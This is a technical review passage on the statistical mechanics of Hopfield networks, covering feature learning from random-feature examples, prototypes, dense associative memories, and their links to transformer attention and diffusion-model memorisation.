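All examples share the same features and differ only in their coefficients. The ordinary Hebb rule stores the $P$ examples as patterns. The load $\alpha=P/N$ and the feature load $\alpha_D=D/N$ describe the network, and their ratio $\alpha/\alpha_D=P/D$ is the number of examples per feature.

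There are also two kinds of overlap. The overlap $m_\nu$ measures agreement with example $\nu$, as before, and the feature overlap

$$\mu_k=\frac1N\sum_i f_i^k s_i$$

measures agreement with feature $k$. An example has only a small overlap with any of its features, about $0.8/\sqrt D$. For 30 features this is 0.15, and it goes to zero as $D$ grows, so in a large network no single example gives a feature away.

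Examples made from the same features resemble each other more than independent random patterns do. With $N = 1{,}000$ neurons and $D = 30$ features, two examples have a typical overlap of 0.12, against 0.03 for independent patterns. The squared overlaps, which set the strength of the crosstalk, are about 14 times larger. When $D$ is much larger than $N$, the extra similarity disappears and the model becomes the standard Hopfield model.

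### From storage through a glass to the features

Negri and colleagues solved the model with the replica method, assuming replica symmetry, and drew the phase diagram for zero temperature. The sign function makes this model harder to solve than the standard one because it mixes all the features nonlinearly. For a large network, it can be replaced by a linear function plus independent noise, so each entry of an example behaves like 0.80 times the weighted sum of features plus 0.60 times a random number. The calculation is then much like the standard one, but with eight or nine averages to solve for instead of three. They did it once for a state that overlaps with a single example and once for a state that overlaps with a single feature.

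By these equations, a network with a feature load of 0.03 recalls its examples only up to an example load of about 0.014, a tenth of the standard limit, because the examples are so alike. Above that load, the network enters a spin-glass phase, in which the stable states match neither the examples nor the features. At an example load of 0.37, the features become attractors and the feature overlap jumps from zero to 0.94.

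The position of this learning transition depends strongly on the number of features. The values below follow from the same zero-temperature equations.

| Feature load α_D | Features in 1,000 neurons | Load at which features become attractors | Examples per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.098 | 9.8 |
| 0.03 | 30 | 0.37 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.80 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 4.1 | 41 |
| 0.13 | 130 | 27 | 210 |

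At a feature load of about 0.138 the required load becomes infinite. Above it, no number of examples turns the features into attractors.

The overlap appears abruptly when the load rises above a critical value, just as recall in the standard model disappears abruptly. A researcher who tested an overloaded network only on its stored examples would see recall fail at a load of 0.014 and could easily conclude that the network was useless at every higher load.

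To test the feature calculation, Negri and colleagues started simulated networks exactly in a feature, let them settle, and measured the remaining overlap. At a feature load of 0.03, the results agreed closely with the theory, including the jump. Finite-size effects were larger at higher loads. To test the calculation for examples, they simulated networks of 2,000 neurons, with 25 samples for each combination of the two loads. The results agreed well with the theory, particularly at small feature loads, though the networks retained their examples slightly beyond the predicted limit. This discrepancy shrank in larger networks.

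Like the standard model's solution, this replica-symmetric solution is incomplete, because its entropy at the storage limit is negative for every positive feature load. The entropy approaches zero as the feature load falls, which Negri and colleagues take as a hint that the corrections are weaker than in the standard model. They note, however, that how far the corrections move the limit cannot be determined from the entropy alone.

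### Why the couplings come to store the features

The coupling between two neurons is a sum over examples, and its average can be worked out by hand. Let $g_{ij}=\frac1D\sum_k f_i^kf_j^k$ measure how consistently neurons $i$ and $j$ agree across the features. In any one example, the weighted sums at the two neurons are Gaussian variables with correlation $g_{ij}$, so the product of their signs averages $\frac2\pi\arcsin g_{ij}$. For many features $g_{ij}$ is small and this is nearly $\frac2\pi g_{ij}$. Summing over $P$ examples gives

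$$J_{ij}\approx\frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha_D}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{D}f_i^kf_j^k+\text{noise}.$$

The sum on the right is the Hebb rule with the features in place of the patterns. The factor in front only rescales the energy, which is equivalent to changing the temperature and has no effect at zero temperature. The noise comes from the limited number of examples, and its variance grows in proportion to $P$. The variance of the feature part grows as $P^2$, so the feature part dominates when $P$ is large. The two variances are equal at about 2.5 examples per feature. At a feature load of 0.03, the transition requires 12 examples per feature, and the feature part then has five times the variance of the noise.

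A network that starts exactly in one feature shows what each source of noise does. Relative to a signal of 1, the variance of the crosstalk at the first update is

$$\alpha_D+\frac{\pi}{2}\,\frac{D}{P}\Big(1+\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha_D\Big).$$

More examples shrink the second term but not the first, which is the interference between the features themselves. With unlimited examples only $\alpha_D$ remains, and the network is exactly a standard Hopfield network that stores $D$ random patterns. It can therefore recover the features only up to a feature load of 0.138. With very many examples, the features are the lowest-energy states up to a load of about 0.05 and metastable from there to 0.138.

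### Unseen examples as fixed points

A Hopfield network that stores patterns also has stable mixtures of them, which the standard theory treats as errors. If the stored patterns are features, however, the data are mixtures of them. Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, tested whether mixtures absent from the training set also become stable.

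The simulations used sparse mixtures, in which each example combines exactly $L$ features with coefficients of $+1$ or $-1$. They started networks of 32,000 neurons at a training example, at a feature, or at a test example built from the same features but absent from the couplings, and averaged the results over 40 samples. As the load increased, the training examples were stable at first and then became unstable, as usual. The learning transition followed at a load that hardly depended on $L$. At a still higher load, the training examples became stable again, and so did the test examples.

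The training examples become stable again at high load, which memorisation does not explain, since memory does not recover when the network is further overloaded. Their stability at low and high load must have different causes, and the test examples help identify the cause at high load. For $L=3$, an example is the majority vote of three features with chosen signs, which is a three-pattern mixture in a Hopfield network that stores the features. Any such mixture is stable once the features are strong enough in the couplings. A network of 32,000 neurons with 320 features has about 43 million possible examples, but the couplings need only some tens of thousands of them to make the features strong enough.

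Mixtures need less noisy couplings than single features. A majority vote of three features has an overlap of one half with each. All three agree at a quarter of the neurons, where the field is $3/2$. At the rest, only two agree and the field is $1/2$, half of what a single feature would supply. The weakest field is 0.375 for five features and 0.31 for seven. Larger $L$ therefore requires less noise, and Kalaj and colleagues found that the transition moves to higher loads as $L$ or the number of features increases. Their replica calculation for mixtures of 3, 5 and 7 features, which again assumes replica symmetry, predicted transitions close to the simulated ones. Mixtures of an even number of features are unstable for two-valued neurons.

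The same signal-to-noise reasoning limits the number of features $D$ at which mixtures are still attractors. The crosstalk in a mixture of $L$ features is of order $\sqrt{LD/N}$, so $D$ can grow in proportion to $N$ if $L$ is fixed, but only as $\sqrt N$ if each example uses all the features ($L=D$). Simulations confirmed both scalings. The dense examples of the original model follow the second scaling, so in the learning phase of Negri and colleagues, at a finite feature load, the features are attractors but neither the old examples nor new ones are.

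Kalaj and colleagues point out that they calculated the transitions for dense training examples, because the sparse case is much harder, but compared them with simulations that used sparse examples. The calculations and simulations agree more closely than this mismatch would lead one to expect. The simulations also start exactly at the state under test, so they show that unseen examples are fixed points but do not measure how much corruption in an example the network can correct.

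### Prototypes and concepts

The simplest hidden structure is a class of noisy copies of one original, called a prototype after the psychologists' term for the typical member of a category. In *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) studied when a Hopfield network forms an attractor at a prototype it has never stored. If each example has a fraction $p$ of its spins flipped, $n$ examples contribute as much to the couplings, on average, as $n(1-2p)^2$ clean copies of the prototype. At $p=0.15$, each example counts for 0.49 of a clean copy.

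McAlister and colleagues stored examples of one prototype in a network of 250 neurons, together with up to 1,000 unrelated random patterns. A network of this size can recall only about 35 such patterns. With enough examples, the network recalled the prototype more often than any other state, and the share of 100,000 probes that ended there rose towards one. By their formula, keeping the chance of a wrong spin below 0.36% takes about 11 examples at $p=0.15$ with 1,000 unrelated patterns. The formula leaves out the scatter among the examples themselves, and including it raises the number to about 16.

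They put the capacity at 0.138 prototypes per neuron because their one-step error formula has the same form as the standard one. That formula alone does not give the limit, even in the standard model. The argument above supports the figure better, because the couplings approach the Hebb rule for the prototypes when there are many examples per class. Their simulations are consistent with it. At 0.05 prototypes per neuron, the attractors lay very close to the prototypes even when the examples were noisy, while at 0.5 per neuron, adding examples did not help.

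When there are only a few examples of each class, a learning rule intermediate between the Hebb and pseudoinverse rules does better. The pseudoinverse rule creates an attractor for each example but none for the class. The Hebb rule doesn't correct for interference between examples of the same class, which damages recall. Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks*, found a rule that has the form of the pseudoinverse rule but corrects for the expected correlations between examples of a class instead of those measured in the training set. Because this leaves the chance details of each example uncorrected, examples of one class can merge.

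They call a state generalising if it overlaps more with the original, which they call the archetype, than with any example. They found three kinds:

- a fully symmetric state, which overlaps equally with all the examples of a class;
- a class-representative state, which favours one example;
- an outlier-excluding state, which favours all the examples except one.

A small calculation with four examples per archetype and 12.5% of spins flipped makes sense of the listed states. Each example has an overlap of 0.75 with the archetype, and a majority vote of the four has an overlap of 0.91. The vote is tied at about 7% of neurons. These ties can be broken in favour of one example, against one example, or by crosstalk, which at low load gives the class-representative, outlier-excluding and symmetric states respectively. All three have the same overlap of 0.91 with the archetype. Benedetti and colleagues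 found archetype overlaps so similar that they could distinguish the states only by their overlaps with individual examples. Their symmetric state also exists only above a minimum load, as expected if crosstalk has to break the ties.

Simulations of networks of up to 8,192 neurons at zero temperature, each started at an archetype, matched the theory almost perfectly at low loads but only qualitatively near the transitions. Replica symmetry breaking matters much more here than in the standard Hopfield model, since allowing for one step of it raised some critical loads by up to 30%. The generalising states are all metastable, because the lowest-energy states are the same as in the standard Hopfield model.

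### Teachers, students and the edge of the glass

Physicists use a teacher and a student to study how many examples are needed to learn a hidden pattern. The teacher is a network that holds the pattern and generates examples at some temperature $T$. The student has to infer the pattern from the examples. With ordinary pairwise couplings, the probability of a candidate pattern is proportional to $\exp\big(\frac{N}{2T}\sum_a m_a^2\big)$, where $m_a$ is its overlap with example $a$. This is the distribution of a Hopfield network with the roles swapped, so that the candidate is the state and the examples are the stored patterns.

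Each example resembles the hidden pattern only below $T=1$, where the student can copy one; at higher temperatures it has to combine many examples. Combining them starts to work at $T=1+\sqrt\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the number of examples per neuron. This is exactly the temperature at which a Hopfield network with random patterns enters its spin-glass phase. Above $T=1$ the student therefore needs more than $(T-1)^2$ examples per neuron, which is 0.25 at $T=1.5$ and 1 at $T=2$.

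Earlier work had established that, for pairwise couplings, the student's paramagnetic phase ends at the same line as that of a network with random patterns. *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting* (Thériault and Tantari, 2024) extended this result to dense networks, in which groups of $p$ neurons interact and the number of examples needed grows as $N^{p-1}$. Below the threshold, the free energy of the student's network equals its value for a plain paramagnet. For the purposes of the theory, this makes the teacher's examples statistically equivalent to random patterns, from which the student cannot learn. So if the student is in its paramagnetic phase, the network with random patterns is too. A replica argument gives the converse, so the two phases must end at the same line.

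The network's state begins to respond collectively to the stored examples at the same amount of data whether the examples are random or have a common source. With random examples, it freezes into a glassy state that contains no hidden pattern, but if the examples have a common source, the network can find it. The onset of the glassy phase measured with random patterns therefore marks the amount of data at which learning from structured examples could begin.

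The result requires the student to use the same $p$ and temperature as the teacher, and the temperature must be high enough that single examples reveal nothing about the hidden pattern. It also covers only one hidden pattern, whereas the earlier model had $D$ features. For $p\geq3$, the transition is a jump, and the uninformed state stays stable beyond it. A student that starts from a random guess then gets stuck, and physicists conjecture that no practical algorithm avoids this, even though the examples contain enough information to recover the pattern. Thériault and Tantari's simulations, with $p=3$ and 512 neurons, started the student near the right answer.

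### The argument that this is feature learning

Negri and colleagues describe their transition as learning and compare it with how deep networks extract features. Their argument has four premises.

1. The features are not in the input. The couplings depend only on the examples, and each example has a vanishing overlap with each feature.
2. With enough examples, every feature is an attractor, so the network has stable states that it was never given.
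3. These states are the components that generated the data, as opposed to some convenient summary of it.
4. The network can combine them to represent data it has not seen.

The first premise is true by construction. The second is well supported by a replica calculation and by simulations that agree with it. The third is also true, even though the limiting couplings determine only the space that the features span. As in a Gaussian Boltzmann machine, rotating the features among themselves leaves these couplings unchanged. The network finds the features because they take the values $\pm1$, as its neurons do. The features are therefore corners of the state space, unlike rotated versions of them. With Gaussian features, the limiting network could not recall anything at a positive feature load. The fourth premise holds for sparse mixtures, but for dense ones only if there are very few features.

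If feature learning means recovering the hidden components of data from examples alone, the conclusion holds for this model. Whether it also holds for networks trained in practice is disputed.

The analysis assumes that features are random, independent and equally important, but in real data some features are more common than others, and they occur together. If the coefficients of one feature had a larger variance, that feature would have a proportionally larger weight in the couplings, and its crosstalk would interfere with the weaker ones. The table of thresholds would no longer apply, and there would probably no longer be a single sharp transition. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* supports this suspicion for restricted Boltzmann machines in the teacher-student setting. When the teacher's patterns are correlated, the student still learns them from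 enough examples, but it passes through several regimes as its data set grows, learning the patterns in increasing detail.

A more serious objection is that the Hebb rule only adds up products of neuron values and does not reduce an error. Its couplings are the correlation matrix of the data, and principal component analysis would extract the same space of features from that matrix. A rule that reduces an error might use the same examples quite differently. *Geometric and dynamical analysis of attractor boundaries and storage limits* (2026) studies Hopfield networks trained by kernel logistic regression, which fits the weights so that each neuron's value can be predicted from the others. Under high load, these networks gave every stored pattern its own sharply bounded basin, on real data as well, and did not merge similar patterns into concepts. The ordinary pseudoinverse rule behaves the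 same way. Whether examples merge into features therefore depends on the learning rule as much as on the data, and the better a rule stores individual examples, the less likely the network is to form features.

Networks trained by gradient steps can also learn features. Boltzmann machines trained this way learned strokes from handwritten digits and combined them in their compositional phase, and trained autoencoders can switch from representing data points to representing features. But these networks have no fixed rule that guarantees this outcome, and the Hebbian threshold of ten or twenty examples per feature can't be used to estimate how much data they need.

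In a trained network, a feature matters because later computations depend on it, so removing it changes the output. In the random-features model, no later computation uses the features. Kalaj and colleagues also note that a random start almost always ends in a glassy state, and that nobody knows how to reach the features without some prior information about them. Negri and colleagues could start their runs at a feature only because they had made the features themselves. Stable unseen examples partly answer the objection that these attractors have no demonstrated use, since finding them requires no knowledge of the features and they show that the network's stable states extend to new data. They would count as use in a task if the network could also repair damaged unseen examples, and repair them better than it repairs states that do not come from the features.

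## Dense associative memories, attention and diffusion models

Hopfield's energy squares each overlap, and the limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron depends on this choice. If a steeper function replaces the square, the network can store far more patterns than it has neurons. With an exponential function, one step of recall becomes attention, the central operation of the transformers behind current language models. The same exponential energy describes a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, if the model fits its training images exactly.

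### Raising the power of the overlap

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square by a higher power $n$:

$$E=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}A_\mu^{\,n},\qquad A_\mu=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i^\mu s_i .$$

The case $n=2$ is the Hopfield model, apart from a constant factor. A state that has an overlap of one half with a pattern gets a quarter of the full energy for $n=2$ but only a sixteenth for $n=4$. Partial matches, which cause crosstalk, therefore contribute less to the energy when $n$ is larger.

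The effect already appears with three neurons. Krotov and Hopfield stored the four patterns (− − −), (− + +), (+ − +) and (+ + −), in which the third value is the exclusive-or of the first two. The other four states are the inverses of these patterns. The overlaps $A_\mu$ are 3, −1, −1 and −1 for a stored pattern, and −3, 1, 1 and 1 for an inverse. For $n=2$ their squares add up to 12 in both cases, so all eight states have the same energy and the network cannot recall the patterns. For $n=3$ their cubes add up to 24 for a stored pattern and −24 for an inverse, so the stored patterns have lower energy and all four are stable.

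For a large network, the signal-and-crosstalk argument works as before. Take $n=4$ and start exactly in pattern 1. The field on neuron $i$ is proportional to $\sum_\mu\xi_i^\mu A_\mu^3$. The first pattern contributes a signal of size $N^3$. Each other pattern has $A_\mu\approx\sqrt N\,z$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, so it contributes a random term with variance $N^3\langle z^6\rangle=15N^3$. Adding up $P$ of these and dividing by the square of the signal gives

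$$\text{relative variance of the crosstalk}=\frac{15P}{N^3},$$

where the pairwise model has $P/N$. The one-step error formula then holds with $15P/N^3$ in place of the load. An error rate of 0.36%, which the pairwise network reaches with 138 patterns in 1,000 neurons, now takes 9.2 million. For general $n$ the factor 15 becomes $1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(2n-3)$, and the number of patterns grows as $N^{n-1}$.

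In the pairwise model this calculation is only the beginning, because errors feed back into the crosstalk. Ota and Taki (2026), in *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons*, show that for $n>2$ this feedback disappears in a large network. An unwanted overlap of size $1/\sqrt N$ produces a field proportional to its $(n-1)$th power. For $n=4$ that is $N^{-3/2}$, too weak to make the overlap grow. What ends recall is the loss of signal, which shrinks as $m^{3}$ when the overlap $m$ with the right pattern falls. Solving for the final state at zero temperature gives the condition

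$$m=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{m^{3}}{\sqrt{30P/N^3}}\right),$$

which has a solution with positive $m$ only up to $P=0.0132N^3$. There, as in the pairwise model, the overlap drops suddenly to zero, from 0.92. The limits for a network of 1,000 neurons follow from Ota and Taki's formulas, with the pairwise values for comparison.

| Neurons per interaction | Patterns are the lowest states up to | Patterns are stable up to | Wrong neurons at the limit | Couplings |
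|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 138 | 1.6% | 500,000 |
| 4 | 6.5 million | 13 million | 4% | 41 billion |
| 6 | 46 billion | 167 billion | 2% | 1.4 million billion |

The last column shows how many couplings the network needs if it stores its memories in them, with one for every group of $n$ neurons. At the capacity limit for $n=4$, 13 million patterns of 1,000 bits come to about 0.3 bits per coupling, almost the same as for $n=2$. The steeper energy stores more because the network has more couplings.

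Bhattacharjee and Martin (2025), in *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise*, calculated the effect of imperfections in those many couplings. Their network couples only groups of distinct neurons, which removes part of the crosstalk and lowers the factor 15 to 6. Random errors added to the couplings act like extra stored patterns. Deleting a random half of the couplings halves the capacity, and keeping only the sign of each one multiplies it by $2/\pi$, as in the pairwise model. In all these cases the capacity still grows as $N^{n-1}$. Errors in the cue reduce the capacity more when the groups are larger. If a fraction $\delta$ of the spins is wrong at the start, the capacity is multiplied by $(1-2\delta)^{2(n-1)}$. With 10% of spins wrong, this factor is 0.64 for pairs and 0.26 for groups of four.

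These results are for a single update, and Bhattacharjee and Martin simulated at most 40 neurons for $n=3$ and 15 for $n=4$. With 15 neurons, the overlap was below 1 even with very few patterns. The simulations support the formula for the average overlap after one step but cannot locate a phase transition.

A network can also exceed the original Hopfield limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron without a steeper energy function. *High-Capacity Generalized Hopfield Networks* (Galitski, 2026) keeps the pairwise energy but makes each neuron a unit vector of $d$ complex numbers, ignoring its overall phase. In simulations, the limit was about 0.62 patterns per neuron for $d=3$ and 2.41 for $d=4$, compared with 0.05 when the neurons were real three-dimensional unit vectors.

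### The glass beyond the new limit

The steeper energy moves the spin-glass phase to higher loads without removing it. For even $n>2$, Ota and Taki find that the spins freeze into a glass at the temperature

$$T_g=1\cdot3\cdots(n-1)\,\sqrt{P/N^{n-1}} .$$

For $n=4$ this is $3\sqrt{P/N^3}$, which goes to zero at low load, whereas the pairwise value $1+\sqrt\alpha$ does not. A lightly loaded dense network therefore has no spin-glass phase competing with its patterns. The patterns compete instead with the paramagnet, which stays locally stable at every temperature because the field on each spin depends on three other spins jointly, and random spins produce almost no field this way.

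At zero temperature the phases appear in the same order as in the pairwise model. Moderate heating can raise the load up to which the patterns remain the lowest states, by as much as 20% for $n=4$, because the heat melts the glass while a recalled pattern stays almost frozen. Ota and Taki assumed replica symmetry throughout and did not test whether it holds.

Storage capacity also depends on the type of neuron. If the neurons take real values and only the sum of their squares is fixed, Ota and Taki's pairwise network cannot store a number of patterns proportional to $N$, but the four-body network still stores up to $0.0099N^3$.

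In *The Spin-Glass Phase-Transition in the Hopfield Model with p-Spin Interactions*, Bovier and Niederhauser proved that this glass exists when neurons interact in groups of $n \geq 4$. No such proof existed for the pairwise model at the time. Above a certain load, which shrinks roughly as $1/n!$, the states that the network visits at low temperature lie almost entirely away from the stored patterns. For large $n$, two copies of the network have an overlap close to 0 or $\pm1$, whereas the pairwise glass is expected to show every value in between. The low-energy states then form separate clusters with no hierarchy of similarity. As $n$ grows, the free energy approaches that of the random energy model, in which each state has an independent random energy. That model appears again below in the discussion of attention and diffusion.

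A steeper energy pushes a trained network away from features and towards prototypes. Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 memories on images of handwritten digits. They adjusted the memories by gradient steps and read out the answer with a single update of ten class neurons. With $n=2$ or 3, a memory looked like a fragment that many digits could share, and the networks with $n=3$ made slightly fewer errors than those with $n=2$. With $n=20$ or 30, the energy peaks so sharply that one memory has to match the whole image, and the memories became blurred complete digits. The setting with the largest capacity for random patterns is therefore not the best one for combining features.

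### An exponential number of patterns

Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a Model of Associative Memory with Huge Storage Capacity*, took the limit of large $n$ and used the energy $E=-\sum_\mu e^{A_\mu}$. They proved that the network can then store $P=e^{cN}$ random patterns, for some $c>0$, and still correct a fixed fraction of wrong spins in each.

The reason is that the exponential lets the nearest pattern outweigh all the rest. If a fraction $\rho$ of the spins is wrong, the state has an overlap of $1-2\rho$ with the right pattern. Recall can fail only if another pattern happens to be about as close. For one random pattern, the chance of an overlap of at least $x$ shrinks as $e^{-N I(x)}$, with

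$$I(x)=\tfrac12\big[(1+x)\ln(1+x)+(1-x)\ln(1-x)\big].$$

Each pattern must be recalled despite interference from every other pattern, which gives about $P^2$ pairs to check. No pair fails if $P^2e^{-N I(1-2\rho)}$ is small, which for $P=e^{cN}$ means $c<\frac12 I(1-2\rho)$. The limit on $P$ is $2^{N/2}$ for undamaged patterns. It falls to about $2^{0.27N}$ if the network must correct errors in 10% of the spins, and to about $2^{0.09N}$ for 25%.

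A fixed table of pairwise couplings could not hold nearly this many patterns. The network has to store each pattern explicitly, which adds $N$ weights per pattern.

### From the exponential energy to attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended this memory to real-valued vectors. Let $s$ be the state and $\xi^\mu$ the stored vectors, both lists of $N$ real numbers. Up to a constant, the energy is

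$$E(s)=\tfrac12\,s\cdot s-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}e^{\beta\,\xi^\mu\cdot s}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how sharply the energy favours the best match. It adds no random noise to the updates. Differentiating with respect to $s$ gives

$$\nabla E=s-\sum_\mu w_\mu\,\xi^\mu,\qquad w_\mu=\frac{e^{\beta\,\xi^\mu\cdot s}}{\sum_\nu e^{\beta\,\xi^\nu\cdot s}} .$$

The weights $w_\mu$ are positive and add up to 1, and the function that computes them is the softmax. Ramsauer and colleagues update the state by setting it to the weighted average:

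$$s^{\text{new}}=\sum_\mu w_\mu\,\xi^\mu .$$

This step never raises the energy. The logarithmic term, with its minus sign, is a concave function of $s$, so it lies on or below its tangent at the current state. Replacing the term with that tangent gives an upper bound on the energy that equals the true energy at the current state. The weighted average minimizes this bound, so the true energy there is no higher than at the current state.

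Suppose that a state has similarities ($\xi^\mu\cdot s$) of 1.0, 0.2 and 0 with three stored vectors. The weights depend strongly on $\beta$:

| Inverse temperature β | Similarity 1.0 | Similarity 0.2 | Similarity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |

At $\beta=10$ one update returns the first vector almost exactly. At $\beta=1$ it returns a blend.

If the process repeats, the first vector loses its extra weight in the blend. For example, a network might store three vectors of length 1, where the first equals the starting state, the second has a similarity of 0.2 to it, and the third is perpendicular to both. At $\beta=1$ the weights settle at 0.34, 0.34 and 0.31, so the final state is nearly the average of the three and hardly depends on the starting state. Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed point: a single stored vector,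 an average over a group of similar vectors, and an average over all of them.

The number of stored vectors matters as well, because many small weights can add up. Ota and Taki worked out the limit for random vectors whose entries are Gaussian with variance 1. A state equal to one stored vector gives it the factor $e^{\beta N}$. The other $P=e^{cN}$ vectors together contribute about $e^{(c+\beta^2/2)N}$ when $\beta$ is small, so recall holds for

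$$c<\beta-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\quad(\beta\le1),\qquad c<\frac12\quad(\beta\ge1).$$

Below $\beta=1$, the combined weight of many weakly similar vectors outweighs the right one, and a sharper softmax helps. Above $\beta=1$, retrieval is limited by the single closest competitor. Sharpening the softmax favours that competitor as much as the right vector, so the storage limit stops rising. The sum over competitors is exactly the partition function of a random energy model, and the two regimes are its two phases. The regime above $\beta=1$ is the condensed phase, where a handful of terms make up almost the whole sum.

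Random Gaussian vectors also differ slightly in length, and the longest have the lowest energy. At low temperature the equilibrium state therefore freezes onto a few unusually long vectors, or spreads over very many if the softmax is too soft and the load is high enough. Recall of a typical vector is metastable at every load. If all the vectors have the same length, none has this energy advantage. The equilibrium phases therefore depend on the details of the stored vectors, while those of polynomial memories mostly do not.

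### What carries over to a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each by a vector. In an attention layer, three learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with all the keys, uses the softmax to turn the results into weights, and returns the weighted average of the values. The query corresponds to the memory's starting state and the keys to its stored vectors, with $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ for keys of $N$ numbers. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) and *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) both note that the match is exact only for a single attention head whose three matrices are all the identity.

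The usual value of $\beta$ is small, but the sharpness of the softmax also depends on the lengths of the queries and keys, which training can change. For random keys of 64 numbers with variance 1 and a query equal to one of them, the right key has an exponent of $64/8=8$. Each of the other keys adds about $e^{1/2}$, so about 1,800 of them together match the right key's weight. With this scaling, the number of keys needed to match it grows as $e^{\sqrt N}$, much more slowly than the $e^{cN}$ of the theory.

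The separate matrix for values breaks the correspondence more seriously. The Hopfield update returns a vector of the same kind as those it compares, so the update can be repeated, lowering the energy each time. An attention layer returns a mixture of values, which need not resemble any key, so there is no energy that the layer must lower. The convergence proof for Hopfield's original network fails in a similar way when the couplings between two units differ by direction. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* matches the two formulas only by replacing the product of two matrices that the memory requires with one free matrix. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) explicitly separates the roles of keys and values, with a query finding items through their keys and the values supplying the content.

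A transformer also applies attention once per layer, and the next layer has different matrices. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that if the stored vectors are well separated, the error remaining after one update is exponentially small. Otherwise, the result of one update differs from the fixed point. In the example above, a single step at $\beta=1$ leaves weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, and the layer would pass on that blend. The phases of the iterated memory describe the state after repeated updates with the same matrices, which a transformer does not perform.

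Finally, the keys come from the text the model is reading. In a Hopfield network the stored patterns are the weights and stay fixed between uses, whereas attention builds a new list of keys for every input, and the trained weights only determine how. Transformers also store associations in their weights. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, describes work on a small two-layer model in which the matrix at the output of the attention block stored learned pairs as sums of outer products. The Hebb rule has the same form, so this matrix is closer to Hopfield's couplings than the keys are.

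Experiments on trained models support the lookup part of the analogy. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a small transformer read 16 random cue-target pairs and then had to give the target for a repeated cue. It reached 100% accuracy, while an LSTM, an older recurrent network, stayed at chance. But Mamba, a network of similar size that does not use attention in this form, reached 97.8%, so success at the task does not show which mechanism a network uses.

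*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) examined the mechanism in tiny two-layer transformers on a similar task. The attention weights formed an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. This is recall by content, but it relies on several components working together. The softmax models also put some attention on irrelevant tokens. When there were many pairs, training from scratch found no solution, so the researchers had to start with few pairs and add more in stages. The difficulty was in learning, whereas the Hopfield limit concerns patterns that a rule has already stored.

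Ramsauer and colleagues used the fixed points to classify the heads of transformer models. Heads in the first layers mostly averaged over everything, while those in higher layers averaged over subsets. Hopfield's theory treats such mixtures as errors, but they appear to be normal in transformers, which weakens any reading of attention as the recall of single memories. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) addresses this wider case by treating the whole context as a distribution to be recalled, and describes the link between attention and associative memory as still under-specified for learned attention.

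### Diffusion models that fit their data exactly

A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate original images from copies with added Gaussian noise, whose strength $\sigma$ varies during training. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps, with $\sigma$ falling towards zero.

For a finite training set, the best possible estimate has an exact formula. Given a noisy image $s$, it is the average of the training images $\xi^\mu$, each weighted by the probability that it was the source:

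$$\hat s=\sum_\mu w_\mu\,\xi^\mu,\qquad w_\mu\propto e^{-|s-\xi^\mu|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Expanding the square gives a term in $|s|^2$, which is the same for every image and cancels. If the training images all have the same length, the $|\xi^\mu|^2$ terms cancel too, leaving $w_\mu\propto e^{\,s\cdot\xi^\mu/\sigma^2}$. This is the softmax of the exponential memory with $\beta=1/\sigma^2$. If $p(s)$ is the probability density of the noisy data, then $-\sigma^2\ln p(s)$ equals the corresponding energy of Ramsauer and colleagues up to a constant.

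*In search of dispersed memories* (Ambrogioni, 2023) established this correspondence for diffusion models trained on discrete patterns. Unlike a transformer, a diffusion model repeats its updates and moves towards attractors. Generation amounts to recall with a falling temperature. At high noise the state drifts towards the average of all the training images, and as $\beta$ rises it settles on one. A model that fits its training set perfectly can therefore end only at a training image. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) points out that diffusion models are more general than associative memories, since they can also learn continuous distributions, which have no list of patterns to recall.

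### The collapse onto single examples

When the images have many dimensions, the diffusion process settles on one of them at a definite noise level. Biroli, Mézard and colleagues analysed this change, called the collapse transition, in 2024. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) explains it with an argument about volumes, which is easy to carry out for data whose $N$ coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1.

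Noise of strength $\sigma$ spreads each training example over a ball whose volume is proportional to $\sigma^N$. The noisy data as a whole fill a volume proportional to $(1+\sigma^2)^{N/2}$. If $P$ balls together are smaller than this, they hardly overlap, and a noisy image lies in only one of them. The model then recalls that example. If they are larger, many examples could have produced the image, and the estimate averages over all of them. The two volumes are equal when

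$$\ln P=\frac N2\ln\Big(1+\frac1{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is also the information that a noisy image carries about its original. Collapse begins when this information is enough to identify one of the $P$ examples.

With $N=100$ and 1,000 training examples, the formula gives a collapse at $\sigma=2.6$, when the noise is still much stronger than the data. A million examples delay it only to $\sigma=1.8$, and delaying it until $\sigma=0.1$ would take about $10^{100}$. For an exact fit, the number of examples needed to prevent memorisation grows exponentially with the dimension.

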